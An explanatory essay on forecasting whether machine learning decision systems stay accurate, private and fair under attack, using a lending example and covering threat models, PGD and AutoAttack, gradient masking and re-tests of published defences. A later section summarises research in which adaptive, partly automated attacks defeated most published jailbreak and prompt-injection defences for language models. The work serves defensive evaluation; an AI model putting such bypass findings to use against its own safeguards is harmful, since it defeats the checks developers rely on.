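# Predicting whether a machine learning decision system will stay trustworthy under attack

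## What a forecast of trustworthiness claims, and how an adversary changes it

Banks, insurers, employers and public agencies use machine learning to help decide whether to lend to someone, whether a payment looks fraudulent and which applicants to interview. A machine learning model is a program that a training algorithm has adjusted until its outputs fit the known outcomes of past cases. A *decision system* is the trained model together with the data sources, rules and people that turn its output into a decision about someone. The wider term is needed because a model's output harms people only through the decisions it leads to. For example, a credit score of 640 harms an applicant if the lender refuses everyone below 650.

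Some of the people these systems judge have good reason to manipulate them, and so do outsiders who want money or private information. Researchers call the study of such manipulation adversarial machine learning. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), counted more than 11,000 papers on it between 2021 and July 2024. Most of them describe an attack or a defence. The harder question is how far anyone can forecast, before a system goes into use, how accurate, private and fair it will remain once people attack it.

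### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is an attitude that affects how readily applicants, regulators or a lender's own staff rely on a system. *Trustworthiness* is a property of the system, the degree to which it keeps stated levels of accuracy, privacy and fairness under stated conditions, whether or not anyone trusts it. Customers may trust an app that leaks their records, so a survey of their trust would not be evidence about the leak. The forecasts discussed here can predict only trustworthiness, and only by degree and under stated conditions, because no system is unconditionally trustworthy.

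In the talk *Can Machine Learning Ever Be Trustworthy?* (2018), David Evans, a computer scientist at the University of Virginia, promised to give reasons why building trustworthy machine learning systems is "inherently impossible" and then to speculate about how to do it anyway. In his slides, he attributed the difficulty to people using machine learning for tasks they cannot specify. A lender that could write down exactly which applicants will repay would not need a trained model. Because it can't, it also has no complete description of correct behaviour to check the model against. Evans argued that the best hope is to verify selected properties, such as that a small change to an input changes the output only slightly. He also cited proofs that some guarantees are impossible for whole classes of data.

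Fourteen months later, Nicolas Papernot of the University of Toronto also began from the missing specification in *What Does It Mean for Machine Learning to Be Trustworthy?* (2020), but he thought designers could supply it. To do so, they need a solid understanding of what legitimate behaviour looks like. He proposed tracing how the training data influences each prediction, which would help expose tampered training records, manipulated inputs and queries that leak private information.

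Research since then has divided roughly along these lines. Some researchers try to prove narrow properties, or to prove that such proofs are impossible. Others test the model by attacking it, or look for something in the model or its data that is easier to measure and correlates with weakness. In March 2025, NIST reported that the widely used learning algorithms still have no security proofs of the kind modern cryptography often relies on, and that engineers adopt most defences because they appear to work.

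### A lender and three ways to attack it

In an invented example, a lender trains a model on 10,000 past borrowers, using their application answers and whether they repaid. It then tests the model on 1,000 other applicants whose outcomes it knows, 500 from group A and 500 from group B. The model decides 450 correctly in each group, so its *clean accuracy*, the share of unaltered test cases it decides correctly, is 90%. The *group fairness gap* is the difference between the groups in some chosen rate. If that rate is accuracy, the gap here is zero.

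These figures are less precise than they look, even without an attacker. With 1,000 test cases, the 95% margin of error around 90% is about two percentage points. The margin is about 2.6 points for each group of 500 and about 3.7 points for the difference between the groups. A measured gap of zero is therefore compatible with a true gap of three points in favour of either group.

*Evasion* means altering an input at decision time so that the model makes a wrong decision. For example, a loan applicant might borrow £5,000 from a friend for a week to raise the bank balance that the model uses. The model then approves a loan it would have refused, even though the applicant is no more able to repay it.

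*Poisoning* means altering the training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wishes. For example, a ring of fraudsters might take out small loans, all listing the same obscure employer, and repay every one on time. After the lender retrains its model on data that includes these loans, the model rates applicants with that employer as more reliable, and the ring then applies for large loans.

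*Membership inference* means using a model's behaviour to work out whether a record was in its training data. Models often give more confident scores to records they trained on than to new ones. Someone who knows a neighbour's details can submit them, see an unusually confident score, and conclude that the neighbour once borrowed from this lender.

Each attack requires different capabilities. In NIST's classification, evasion generally requires control over the input, poisoning requires control over training data, and membership inference requires only the ability to send queries and read the answers. A lender that guards its records closely may therefore have protected itself against poisoning but done nothing to prevent membership inference.

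### Saying who the attacker is

A *threat model* is a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can change. In the standard account, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) argued that without a threat model, a claim of robustness is often either impossible to refute or trivially easy to refute. The lender's claim would be impossible to refute if the lender could dismiss every successful attack as not the sort it meant. It would be trivially easy to refute if any attack counted, including stealing the password to the loan database.

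The attacker's goal narrows the problem by limiting which errors matter. Carlini and colleagues gave the example of malware detection, where a defender may care only about malicious programs that pass as harmless, not about harmless ones that the detector flags. Similarly, a lender worried about fraud may care only about bad applications that it approves.

A forecast needs a limit on what the attacker can change, and that limit depends on the domain. Research on images usually lets the attacker change each pixel by no more than a small fixed amount, on the assumption that this doesn't alter the correct answer. Carlini and colleagues admitted that this limit is a poor match for real threats, but they thought a model that fails even there will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions. A loan applicant doesn't change every number on a form by 1%, so a more sensible limit for the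 lender would specify which fields an applicant can falsify and by how much.

A *white-box* attacker has complete knowledge of the model and its defences, while a *black-box* attacker knows little or nothing beyond the answers to queries. Carlini and colleagues recommended assuming complete knowledge, following a rule cryptographers have held since the nineteenth century. The rule is that security should rest only on a small secret that is easy to replace and that nobody can extract by querying the system, because the method will leak sooner or later. A model that withstands a white-box attacker also withstands a black-box one, but the reverse does not follow.

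Later accounts also considered the attacker's resources. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) lists computing effort alongside knowledge and constraints, and Evans (2019), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, asked how much an attacker can spend. Spending limits are relevant to financial crime because few people will spend £20,000 to obtain a £5,000 loan.

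With a threat model in place one can define the quantity that most of the research tries to predict. Write *f* for the model, *x* for an application, *y* for the correct decision and *A(x)* for the set of altered versions of *x* that the threat model allows, counting *x* itself among them. Then

clean accuracy = P[ *f(x)* = *y* ]

robust accuracy = P[ *f(x′)* = *y* for every *x′* in *A(x)* ]

*Robust accuracy* is the share of test cases that the model still decides correctly under the worst alteration allowed. It can never exceed clean accuracy. If allowed alterations can overturn 200 of the lender's 900 correct decisions, robust accuracy is 70%. Measuring clean accuracy takes one run of the model per applicant, but robust accuracy depends on every member of *A(x)*, usually too many to try, so in practice people estimate it.

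### The parts of a testable forecast

A testable forecast of trustworthiness has five parts: a property, a level, a threat model, a confidence and a period. For the lender, a forecaster might be 95% confident that, in the twelve months after launch, the model will decide at least 80% of applications correctly, even if every applicant knows how it works and may overstate income by up to 10%. An auditor could check this by sampling that year's applications, trying the permitted overstatements on each, and counting the decisions that stay correct under all of them. If only 70% do, the forecast was wrong. "This model is robust" can't be checked this way because it contains none of the five parts. Even the property is unclear, since "robust" could refer to accuracy, privacy or fairness.

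The threat model comes from security research. The rest of the forecast has a longer history in software reliability, where engineers had to decide whether a program was fit to fly an aircraft or shut down a reactor. In the main source, *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) insisted that wherever people treat risk in numbers, software should have numerical requirements too, and a rigorous demonstration that it meets them. They also showed that the right measure depends on how the system is used. A failure rate per hour suits a controller that runs all the time, while a probability of failure on demand suits an emergency shutdown system that acts only when something else has gone wrong. A loan model is more like the shutdown system, so it is natural to measure its failure rate per application.

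A level of trustworthiness also means little without a period and a volume of use. One requirement for civil aircraft was fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that, at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure over thirty years.

Another reason for an end date is that systems change. The lender will retrain its model, and a forecast about the old version may not hold for the new one. *Human-on-the-Bridge* (2026), a paper on evaluating AI agents, describes the same problem with red teams, the people who attack a system on its owner's behalf. A red team may find important weaknesses in one release, and then nobody tests the next one as hard.

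Confidence is the part of a forecast most often missing. In their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini proposed pairing each claim with a level of confidence in it, and said that more emphasis on confidence would be the main change if they rewrote the earlier paper. The same evidence justifies less confidence in a bold claim than in a modest one. Confidence also affects how we judge a forecaster, since one failure does not discredit someone who was 95% sure, but five failures in twenty such forecasts would be hard to excuse. In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini had already described keeping score this way for software, by running several prediction methods on one product's failure record, comparing each method's predictions with what then happened, and learning which methods to believe.

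### Forecasting under ordinary use

When nobody is attacking, there is a simple and well-understood way to make a forecast from tests. If a failure has true rate *p* and the tests are independent, the chance that *n* tests in a row all pass is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. If the true rate were higher than that, at least 95 in 100 such series of *n* tests would turn up a failure.

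Statisticians call this the rule of three, and doctors have used it for decades. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons who reported no complications from keyhole operations, for any series of more than thirty patients.

The rule applies to a serious failure that the lender has not yet seen, such as approving an applicant with no income and three current defaults. It doesn't help with overall accuracy, because the model makes ordinary mistakes in 10% of cases. If none of the 1,000 test cases produced such a failure, the lender can be 95% confident that its rate is at most 0.3%. To claim a rate of at most one in 10,000, the lender would need about 30,000 tests without such a failure, three times the number of people in the training data. If one failure occurs, the 3 in the formula becomes roughly 4.7, and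 the lender would need about 47,000 tests.

The bound is easy to misuse as an estimate. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, considered a new contrast agent for X-rays that had caused no serious reaction in 167 patients. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8% for the reaction rate. But the old agent caused such reactions in only 0.15% of patients. Taking that into account, Winkler, Smith and Fryback's assumptions give a best estimate of 0.022%, about one-eightieth of the limit.

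Their other example is Smith's newborn daughter, the first baby to test positive in a screening programme after about 13,000 correct negatives. Using the rule's upper limit as the false-alarm rate gives a 1.8% chance that she had the disorder, while using their best estimate gives 5.3%. The upper limit seems cautious, but it made the danger look smaller. A lender could make the same mistake with a fraud alarm by assuming the highest plausible false-alarm rate and then dismissing real alarms.

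Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar limit by another route. They asked how long a program that has run for a time *t₀* without failing will keep running. For an observer with no prior opinion, the chance of surviving a further time *t* is *t₀*/(*t₀* + *t*). This result depends on how they chose to represent having no prior opinion, and they conceded that the choice was open to quibbles. When *t* equals *t₀*, the chance is one half, so a program that has run for a thousand hours without failure has even odds of running for another thousand. Similarly, if the lender's system has handled 1,000 applications without a gross failure, the odds are about even that the next 1,000 will also be free of one.

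A strong prior belief can raise the odds, but then the confidence comes mostly from the belief rather than the testing. In one example, an observer can conclude after 1,000 hours of testing that the program has an even chance of lasting a million hours only if they gave it a 46% chance before the test began. Faster computers have since made very long simulated tests practical. By 2011 Littlewood and Strigini thought that this had made other doubts more important, such as whether the procedure that marks each test as passed or failed is itself reliable. Lenders face a version of that problem because they never find out whether the people they turned away would have repaid.

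### When somebody chooses the inputs

All of this arithmetic holds only if the test cases are statistically representative of the inputs in operational use, as Littlewood and Strigini pointed out. A program's reliability is specific to the environment it runs in, and they knew of no way to test in one environment and predict for another. They were writing about equipment that fails by accident. An attacker changes the environment deliberately, by choosing inputs after the lender has finished testing.

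A little algebra shows how much this can matter. Let *a* be the share of applications that come from attackers and *q* the rate at which those applications make the model fail. The failure rate that the lender experiences is

(1 − *a*) × *p* + *a* × *q*

Suppose the lender has run its 30,000 tests and *p* is one in 10,000. A fraudster finds the one odd combination of answers that triggers the failure and uses it every time, so *q* is 1. If these applications make up only 1% of the total, the overall failure rate is about 1%, a hundred times what the tests supported. The tests were sound and the estimate of *p* was right, but the tests provided no information about *q*, which depends on how well the attacker can search for failures, or about *a*, which depends on how many people find the attack worthwhile.

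Faults too rare to matter in ordinary use still matter under attack, because an attacker who learns of one can trigger it immediately. Littlewood and Strigini cited data on some large software systems in which about a third of the faults caused an error only once in every 5,000 years of running. Random testing won't give much warning of such faults. Carlini and colleagues calculated that if a system fails one time in a billion, a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of showing a failure.

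In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues at DeepMind (2018) measured in simulation how much faster a guided search finds failures than random testing. They trained agents to keep a humanoid body standing and to drive a car round a track, and counted a fall or a collision with a wall as a failure. To guide the search, they trained a second model to predict failure, using records of earlier versions of the same agent, which fell and crashed far more often. The search drew a batch of random starting conditions, ran the agent only on the one with the highest predicted chance of failure, and repeated this until the agent failed.

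| Task | Random testing | Guided search |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 110,000 episodes | 33 episodes |
| Driving | 1,000 episodes | 5 episodes |

The figures are the expected number of episodes before the first failure, taking the median of five agents. By the rule of three, a random tester would need more than 300,000 episodes for a 95% chance of seeing the humanoid fall at least once, which is more than its training took. The team also tried to rank 50 versions of the humanoid agent by random testing. Thirty-six never fell during the evaluation, so random testing could not distinguish between them, although the guided search soon found failures in the weaker ones.

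The searcher in this experiment could choose only starting conditions that ordinary use could have produced, so the gain came from selection alone. Uesato and colleagues also observed that an attacker who knows the chance of failure for each starting condition does best by simply running the worst one again and again, as the fraudster does with the odd combination of answers.

The factor of about 3,000 for the humanoid should not be applied to lending. The searcher had the agent's training history, which a fraudster outside the lender would not have, and the method works only if the weaker versions fail in ways related to how the final version fails. A lender can also make searching harder, for example by limiting how often one person may apply. The threat model should include all of these factors because each changes *q*.

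Guided search can also help a forecaster. Uesato and colleagues corrected for the deliberate choice of hard cases and could then estimate the humanoid's ordinary failure rate to within a factor of three from 15,000 episodes, where random testing needed about 510,000. But this ordinary rate is *p*, the failure rate when nobody is choosing the inputs.

The rule of three doesn't apply to attacks, so 1,000 failed attacks don't show that the next one has less than a 0.3% chance of succeeding. The rule needs independent draws from the same population as future use. Testers try only the attacks they know and think worth trying, and the attack that eventually succeeds may be one that somebody designs next year after studying this particular model. Carlini and colleagues called robustness a negative goal because the defender has to show that no attack within the threat model works, and even a long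 list of failed attacks is evidence mainly about the attacks on the list.

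## Testing a model by attacking it

The most direct way to predict how well a model will withstand attacks is to attack it first. A tester takes cases with known answers, searches for an allowed change to each one that makes the model decide wrongly, and counts the cases where the search fails. Most published claims of robustness rest on such counts. Other researchers have since repeated many of these tests with stronger attacks, so we can check how far off the original figures were.

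### Why an attack gives only an upper bound

For a test set of *n* cases, robust accuracy becomes

R = (1/*n*) × Σ min 1[ *f(x′)* = *yᵢ* ]

where the sum runs over the cases, the minimum runs over every *x′* in *A(xᵢ)*, and 1[ ] equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. Because of the minimum, a single bad alteration is enough to make a case count as zero.

An attack is a procedure *a* that picks one altered version, *a(xᵢ)*, of each case. The tester therefore measures

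R*ₐ* = (1/*n*) × Σ 1[ *f(a(xᵢ))* = *yᵢ* ]

Since *a(xᵢ)* is one of the versions over which the minimum runs, each term in R*ₐ* is at least as large as the matching term in R, so R ≤ R*ₐ* for any attack. A successful attack proves that the model has a weakness, because anyone can feed the altered case to the model and see the mistake. If the attack fails, we know only that this procedure didn't find a mistake.

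Suppose the lender's tester runs an attack that overturns 270 of the model's 900 correct decisions. That leaves 630 correct out of 1,000, so robust accuracy is at most 63%. The true figure may be lower, because a different attack could overturn some of those 630. Suppose a second attack overturns 240 decisions, including 60 that the first one missed. Alone, it would give a limit of 66%, but together the two attacks overturn 330 decisions, which lowers the limit to 57%. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) recommends combining attacks in this way, case by case.

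The 63% is a firm upper limit only for these 1,000 applicants. For the population they came from, the margin of error is about three points, so the lender should allow for a limit as high as 66%. Attacks cannot establish a lower limit, which requires a certificate, a proof that no allowed alteration changes a given decision.

### Projected gradient descent, step by step

*A(x)* usually has far too many members to try them all, so the tester needs a guided search. The most common is *projected gradient descent*, or PGD. It relies on a *loss*, a number that rises as the model moves towards a wrong answer. The loss is usually cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. The *gradient* of the loss is the rate at which the loss changes with each input number. An attacker with full access to the model can calculate the gradient directly.

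The search goes as follows:

1. Start at the true case, or at a random point within the allowed limit.
2. Calculate the gradient at the current point.
3. Move each input number a small step in the direction that raises the loss.
4. If any number has gone past its limit, bring it back to the limit. This is the projection.
5. Repeat from step 2, often for hundreds of rounds, and check whether the decision has changed.

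For a threat model that limits the change to each number separately, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, write one round as

*xₖ₊₁* = Proj( *xₖ* + α × sign(∇L(*xₖ*, *y*)) )

where α is the step size and ∇L is the gradient.

A toy model scores loan applicants as 0.3 × income + 0.2 × savings − 10, with both amounts in thousands of pounds, and approves anyone who scores above zero. An applicant with an income of £28,000 and savings of £5,000 scores −0.6, and the model correctly refuses the loan. Under the threat model, the applicant can misstate each figure by up to £2,000. Both gradients are positive, so each step of the attack raises both figures by £1,000. The first step reaches £29,000 and £6,000, which scores −0.1. The second reaches £30,000 and £7,000, which scores 0.4, and the model approves the loan. A third step would exceed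 the limit, and the projection would undo it.

If the limit were £1,000, the search would end at −0.1 and the refusal would stand. Because the score is a straight-line formula, this failure would prove that no allowed alteration could reverse the refusal. A failed PGD search on a neural network doesn't prove this, because the network's loss has many peaks and PGD can stop at a low one while a higher one lies elsewhere within the limit.

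The result therefore depends on how hard the tester searches. Tramèr and colleagues re-tested a defence that combines several deliberately different models. Its designers had reported 48.4% robust accuracy using ten rounds of attack. With the defence unchanged, tripling the step size cut this to 26%. Using 50 rounds brought it to 20%, and 250 rounds to 10%. Repeating the search three times from different starting points gave 7%, and adding another kind of attack eventually reduced it to zero.

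### What AutoAttack adds

In 2020, most designers of defences still chose the settings of the attacks used to test them. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) attributes many bad evaluations to a fixed step size, an unsuitable loss and a lack of variety among attacks. To address these problems, it proposes AutoAttack, a suite of four attacks whose settings stay the same for every model.

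| Part | How it searches | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD with cross-entropy | PGD that adjusts its own step size | Nobody has to choose a step size |
| Auto-PGD with a ratio loss | The same search, aimed at up to nine wrong answers in turn | Copes with models that give extreme scores |
| FAB | Looks for the smallest change that alters the decision | Succeeds on some cases that PGD misses |
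| Square Attack | Tries random changes and keeps the useful ones | Needs no gradient |

Auto-PGD starts with steps twice the allowed limit to explore widely. At set checkpoints, it halves the step size and restarts from the best point so far if fewer than 75% of recent steps raised the loss or if progress has stopped.

The ratio loss deals with a subtler problem. Let *z* be the scores that the model gives to the possible answers, *z_y* the score of the correct one, and *z*₍₁₎ and *z*₍₃₎ the highest and third-highest scores. The basic version is

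−( *z_y* − highest wrong score ) / ( *z*₍₁₎ − *z*₍₃₎ )

The loss is positive only when the model is wrong. Multiplying every score by ten leaves it unchanged, since the top and bottom of the fraction both grow tenfold. The formula needs at least three possible answers, and the version in AutoAttack needs four. A lender whose model only approves or refuses would need a different loss. Croce and Hein designed and tested AutoAttack on image classifiers.

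A case counts as robust only if it survives all four attacks. Using different attacks helps because each one sometimes fails badly. On at least one model, the cross-entropy attack alone gave a robust accuracy 89 points higher than the best of the four attacks did. The largest such gap was 70 points for Square Attack and 59 for FAB, but less than 12 for the ratio-loss attack. Croce and Hein proposed the suite as a minimum test for new defences and did not claim it was the strongest possible attack.

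### Gradient masking

A gradient-based search can fail even when the model is no harder to fool, because the gradients give the search no useful direction toward the harmful alterations that still exist within the limit. Researchers call this *gradient masking*.

One reason PGD can fail is that the model is extremely confident. The gradient of cross-entropy shrinks as the probability the model gives the correct answer approaches 1. If the model is confident enough, the computer rounds the gradient to zero and PGD stays where it started. Croce and Hein found a model with 81.30% clean accuracy that kept 79.67% under their cross-entropy attack but only 40.22% under their full suite of attacks. In a separate experiment, they divided this model's output scores by a constant, which changed none of its decisions, and ordinary PGD began to work.

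Athalye and colleagues described three other ways to get the same result. Some defences include an operation, such as rounding, that has no usable gradient. Others add randomness, so the gradient from one run is a poor guide to the next. A third group passes the input through so many calculations that the gradient vanishes or explodes. In each case the researchers could recover a useful direction for the attack, for example by approximating the operation or averaging over the randomness.

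They also listed five warning signs:

- A one-step attack does better than a many-step one.
- An attacker who sees only the model's answers does better than one with full access.
- An attack with no limit on the size of the change still sometimes fails.
- Random guessing finds mistakes that the gradient search missed.
- Raising the limit does not raise the success rate.

Tramèr and colleagues recognised that one defence's claimed accuracy under attack was too high to be possible. Its designers reported nearly 40% accuracy on photographs in ten classes, even when the attacker could change each colour value by half its full range. Such an attacker can turn every picture into the same grey square, so no model could do better than guessing, which gives 10%. Because accuracy fell as the limit grew, the designers had concluded that they were not masking gradients.

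Finding none of the five warning signs is weaker evidence than finding them, because the signs don't cover every case of masking, as Athalye and colleagues themselves warned. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) objected that researchers had begun to treat a clean result as sufficient evidence of real robustness.

### How the claims held up

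A published robustness figure is a forecast that nobody will do better within the stated threat model. Three large re-tests checked such forecasts.

Athalye and colleagues examined the nine defenses from ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference, that claimed robustness against an attacker with full access but offered no proof. Seven relied on masked gradients, and new attacks defeated six of these completely and one partly. The other two claims held.

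Tramèr and colleagues re-tested thirteen later defences from ICLR and two similar conferences. By then nearly all designers were testing against adaptive attacks, up from about a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. Yet all thirteen defences proved less robust than their designers had claimed. Designers had often reused an attack that beat an earlier defence without working out how to adapt it to their own.

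Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 models that don't use randomness. For 48 of them, accuracy under attack was lower than the designers had reported, and for the other it differed by 0.03 points. The drop exceeded ten points in 13 cases and thirty points in eight. They also ran nine tests on defences that use randomness. Accuracy was lower than reported in all nine, and by more than ten points in seven.

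The table shows some of the results, including one defence that held. *Adversarial training* means training a model on altered cases that an attack generates during training. Datasets and limits vary between rows, so only the two figures within a row are comparable.

| Re-test | Defence | Robust accuracy claimed | Found later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athalye and colleagues | Coarser encoding of colours, plus adversarial training | 80% | 30% |
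| | Cleaning each image with a generative model | 46% | 9% |
| | Random resizing and padding | 32.8% | 0% |
| | Cascade adversarial training | 16% | 15% |
| Tramèr and colleagues | Error-correcting codes | 57% | under 5% |
| | Jumpy network units, plus adversarial training | 50% | 0.16% |
| | Blending each input with other images | about 57% | 43.9% |
| | Adversarially trained detectors | 55% | 37% |
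| Croce and Hein | Standard adversarial training | 47.04% | 44.04% |
| | Adversarial training with extra unlabelled images | 62.5% | 59.53% |
| | Bilateral adversarial training | 58.6% | 29.35% |

Because the claimed figures are upper bounds, the errors are all overestimates, but they vary widely in size. In the individual results that Croce and Hein published, the median claim was only about four points too high, yet several models fell from over 30% to almost nothing. Subtracting the average error from every claim would therefore give the wrong figure for nearly all of the models.

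The type of defence is a better guide. Plain adversarial training, with a strong search inside the training loop, usually lost a few points. Defences that added some device to the model or its inputs often lost much more. There are exceptions, such as the bilateral version in the table. Adversarial training also works less well when the attack it trains on is weak. Athalye and colleagues found that the colour-encoding defence did worse than adversarial training alone because its designers had trained it against a comparatively weak attack.

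These re-tests don't give a failure rate for defences in general. Athalye and colleagues examined a whole category of defences from one conference, so their result is the easiest to interpret. Tramèr and colleagues chose defences to illustrate distinct ideas, and Croce and Hein could not obtain every model they asked for. Some defences also appear in more than one re-test, so adding the totals would count them more than once.

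### Where image classifiers stand

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that scores image classifiers with AutoAttack. *VanillaBench* (2026) calls it the most widely used standardised benchmark for adversarial robustness. Its best-known table reports results on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, when the attacker can change each colour value by up to 8 steps out of 255, or about 3%.

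As of April 2026, the model with the best robust accuracy in that table scored 73.71%, with a clean accuracy of 93.68%. Its training used 300 million additional synthetic images. An ordinary model in the same table has a clean accuracy of 94.78% and a robust accuracy of zero. The original adversarially trained model from 2018 is still listed at 44.04%, the figure Croce and Hein found in 2020, so its designers' claim has stayed within about three points of the result from the best known attack for eight years.

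Models have improved greatly since 2018, but a barely visible change can still fool the leading one on more than a quarter of the pictures. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the leading model on RobustBench has a robust accuracy of 42.66% and a clean accuracy of 75.22%. *VanillaBench* finds that the gap in clean accuracy between robust and ordinary models has narrowed but remains substantial, especially on CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-10 table has no entries dated 2025 or 2026, which may mean that progress has stalled or only that people have stopped submitting models.

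The leaderboard also provides a check on AutoAttack by listing the lowest known accuracy under any attack next to AutoAttack's own result. Only four of the 98 defended models for CIFAR-10 have a lowest known accuracy more than one percentage point below AutoAttack's figure. One of the four would top the table on its AutoAttack score of 75.28%, but a further attack reduced it to 73.10%. Another fell from 71.28% to 64.20%. The largest drop was for a model with the jumpy network units. Its claimed accuracy was 52.4%, which AutoAttack reduced to 18.50% and a longer run of two of AutoAttack's component attacks reduced to 7.40%.

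Four in 98 is probably too favourable a record. RobustBench discourages defences that rely on randomness or run an optimisation loop when they classify an image, and these are among the kinds for which automatic attacks most often give misleading results. Also, not every model on the list has faced an attack designed for it, though the maintainers invite such attacks, partly so that designers don't simply learn to beat AutoAttack. An AutoAttack score is therefore a reasonable forecast of what the next attacker will find in a plain adversarially trained classifier, but much weaker evidence about an unusual defence.

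### The same mistake with language models

Lenders and other firms now also use language models to read letters, bank statements and messages. Attackers can try a *jailbreak*, which gets the model to produce something its developer has forbidden, or a *prompt injection*, which hides instructions in material that the model reads on someone else's behalf. The attacker can rewrite the text completely, so no limit like the 3% one on colour values applies, and *A(x)* is much harder to define or search.

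*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) re-tested twelve published defences against these attacks. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. The researchers, who included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, achieved success rates above 90% against most of the defences.

The twelve defences worked in four ways. Some added instructions to the model's prompt. A fixed set of known attacks had success rates as low as 1% against two of these, but an adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time. Others trained the model on examples of attacks. The attack success rate against one of these rose from a reported 2% to 96% under adaptive attacks. A third group used a separate filter to spot malicious text. Three filters let through more than 90% of the adaptive attacks, and the fourth let through 71%. The last group relied on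 a secret check. The search defeated one of these defences 76% of the time without knowing how the check worked and 95% of the time with full knowledge.

The last two figures matter when choosing a threat model. Keeping the method secret made the attack harder, but an attacker who knew nothing about the method still succeeded in three out of four tries.

Nasr and colleagues attributed the false confidence to how the defences had been tested. Designers had often reused a fixed collection of attacks that had worked on earlier models, or had run a general-purpose attack without adapting it. A fixed collection can reveal a weakness, but a defence may do well on it merely because its designers trained it on similar examples. The researchers warned that their attacks' success rates aren't comparable across defences, because they followed each original paper's differing procedure.

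### How much of the attack can a program do?

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that no program could attack every new defence properly. For each of the thirteen defences they attacked, somebody had to read the design, guess where it was weak and choose a suitable loss, and no single strategy would have beaten them all. If a program could do this work, a forecaster could test a model with little effort and repeat the test after each change.

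AutoAttack, which runs a fixed suite of attacks, can do much of the testing on standard image classifiers. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) used a program to assemble the suite as well, building it from AutoAttack's component attacks. These tools automate the search for a successful attack once somebody has described the problem in a suitable form. They don't identify the component that makes an unfamiliar defence look strong.

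With language models, programs now do more of the trial and error. In the tests by Nasr and colleagues, one language model proposed attacks on another, received a score for each and used the scores to revise its attacks. The researchers still chose the attack method for each defence and checked the successes by hand, because automatic graders can also be manipulated.

The researchers also held a competition with more than 500 human attackers. On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69% and the human attackers collectively succeeded in all of them. Hundreds of people may together have put in much more effort than went into the automated search, so the comparison doesn't show that a typical person beats the search. But a tester who relied on this search alone would have declared 31% of those scenarios safe when they were not.

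### The dispute over worst-case testing

Critics of worst-case testing object that it measures how a model performs against attacks nobody carries out. A real fraudster rarely has a copy of the lender's model, a cluster of fast computers and weeks to spend on an attack. Robust accuracy is also calculated as if every applicant were making the strongest possible attack.

The lender's figures show how much this assumption matters. Clean accuracy is 90%, and accuracy under the attack test is at most 63%. If 2% of applicants attack as well as the tester did, and are otherwise like the rest, overall accuracy is 0.98 × 90% + 0.02 × 63%, or about 89.5%. In that case, 63% would be far too low as a prediction of next year's accuracy.

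Defenders of worst-case testing reply that designers have a poor record of judging which attacks are unrealistic. The designers of the random resizing defence dismissed a stronger attack, which averages over many random choices, as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues carried out such an attack and reduced the defence's accuracy from 32.8% to zero. They also argued against artificially limiting the attacker's computing power, since making an attack take ten seconds instead of one does not make a defence more robust. Nasr and colleagues refuse to count a defence as secure if an attacker can beat it with a day on rented hardware.

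This argument about cost is stronger for some attackers than for others. The expense of a day of computing may well deter a person who wants one small loan, but it is trivial for someone who can reuse the result against thousands of accounts. Nasr and colleagues beat every filter they tried, but they still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attacks.

Attackers can submit only the applications they know will succeed. The model then gets all of theirs wrong, and if 2% of applicants are attackers, overall accuracy is 88.2%. That share is also unlikely to stay fixed. If a fifth of applicants use the method and all these attacks succeed, accuracy falls to 72%. More people have reason to try an attack when it is easier, so a forecaster needs to know how well the best attack works even if few people use it today.

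The critics are right that robust accuracy alone does not predict what the lender will experience. But it is better to correct for this by testing with the strongest attack available and stating separately how many people will use it and how well. Weakening the attack builds a guess about attackers into the result, where nobody can check it. The 48.4% claimed for the combined models accurately measured what happens when an attacker gives up after ten rounds, but nobody had given a reason why an attacker would stop then.

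## Mathematical guarantees and their limits

A certificate proves that no allowed alteration changes a given decision, so the share of decisions that are both correct and certified is a lower limit on robust accuracy, which attack tests cannot provide. The proofs are easy for simple models but take a lot of computation for large ones, and they cover only the alterations specified in advance.

### A certificate checked by hand

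Suppose the lender uses the formula

score = 0.8 × income − 0.5 × debt

and approves anyone who scores above zero. Both figures are standardised, so 0 is the average applicant and 1 is one standard deviation above average. The threat model lets an applicant misstate each figure by up to 0.1. The most that an applicant can gain is 0.8 × 0.1 from overstating income and 0.5 × 0.1 from understating debt, or 0.13 in total. Any decision with a score further than 0.13 from zero therefore has a certificate.

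An applicant with an income of −0.25 and a debt of 0.2 scores −0.3 and is refused. No permitted misstatement can turn that refusal into an approval, because misstatements can raise the score by at most 0.13. An applicant who scores −0.1 is also refused, but could be approved by using the full allowance to raise the score to 0.03. The test is exact for a linear formula, so every decision with a score less than 0.13 from zero can be overturned.

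The proof shows that a decision is stable, not that it is correct. If the applicant at −0.3 would have repaid, the certified decision is wrong. Researchers therefore report *certified accuracy*, the share of test cases with both a correct decision and a certificate.

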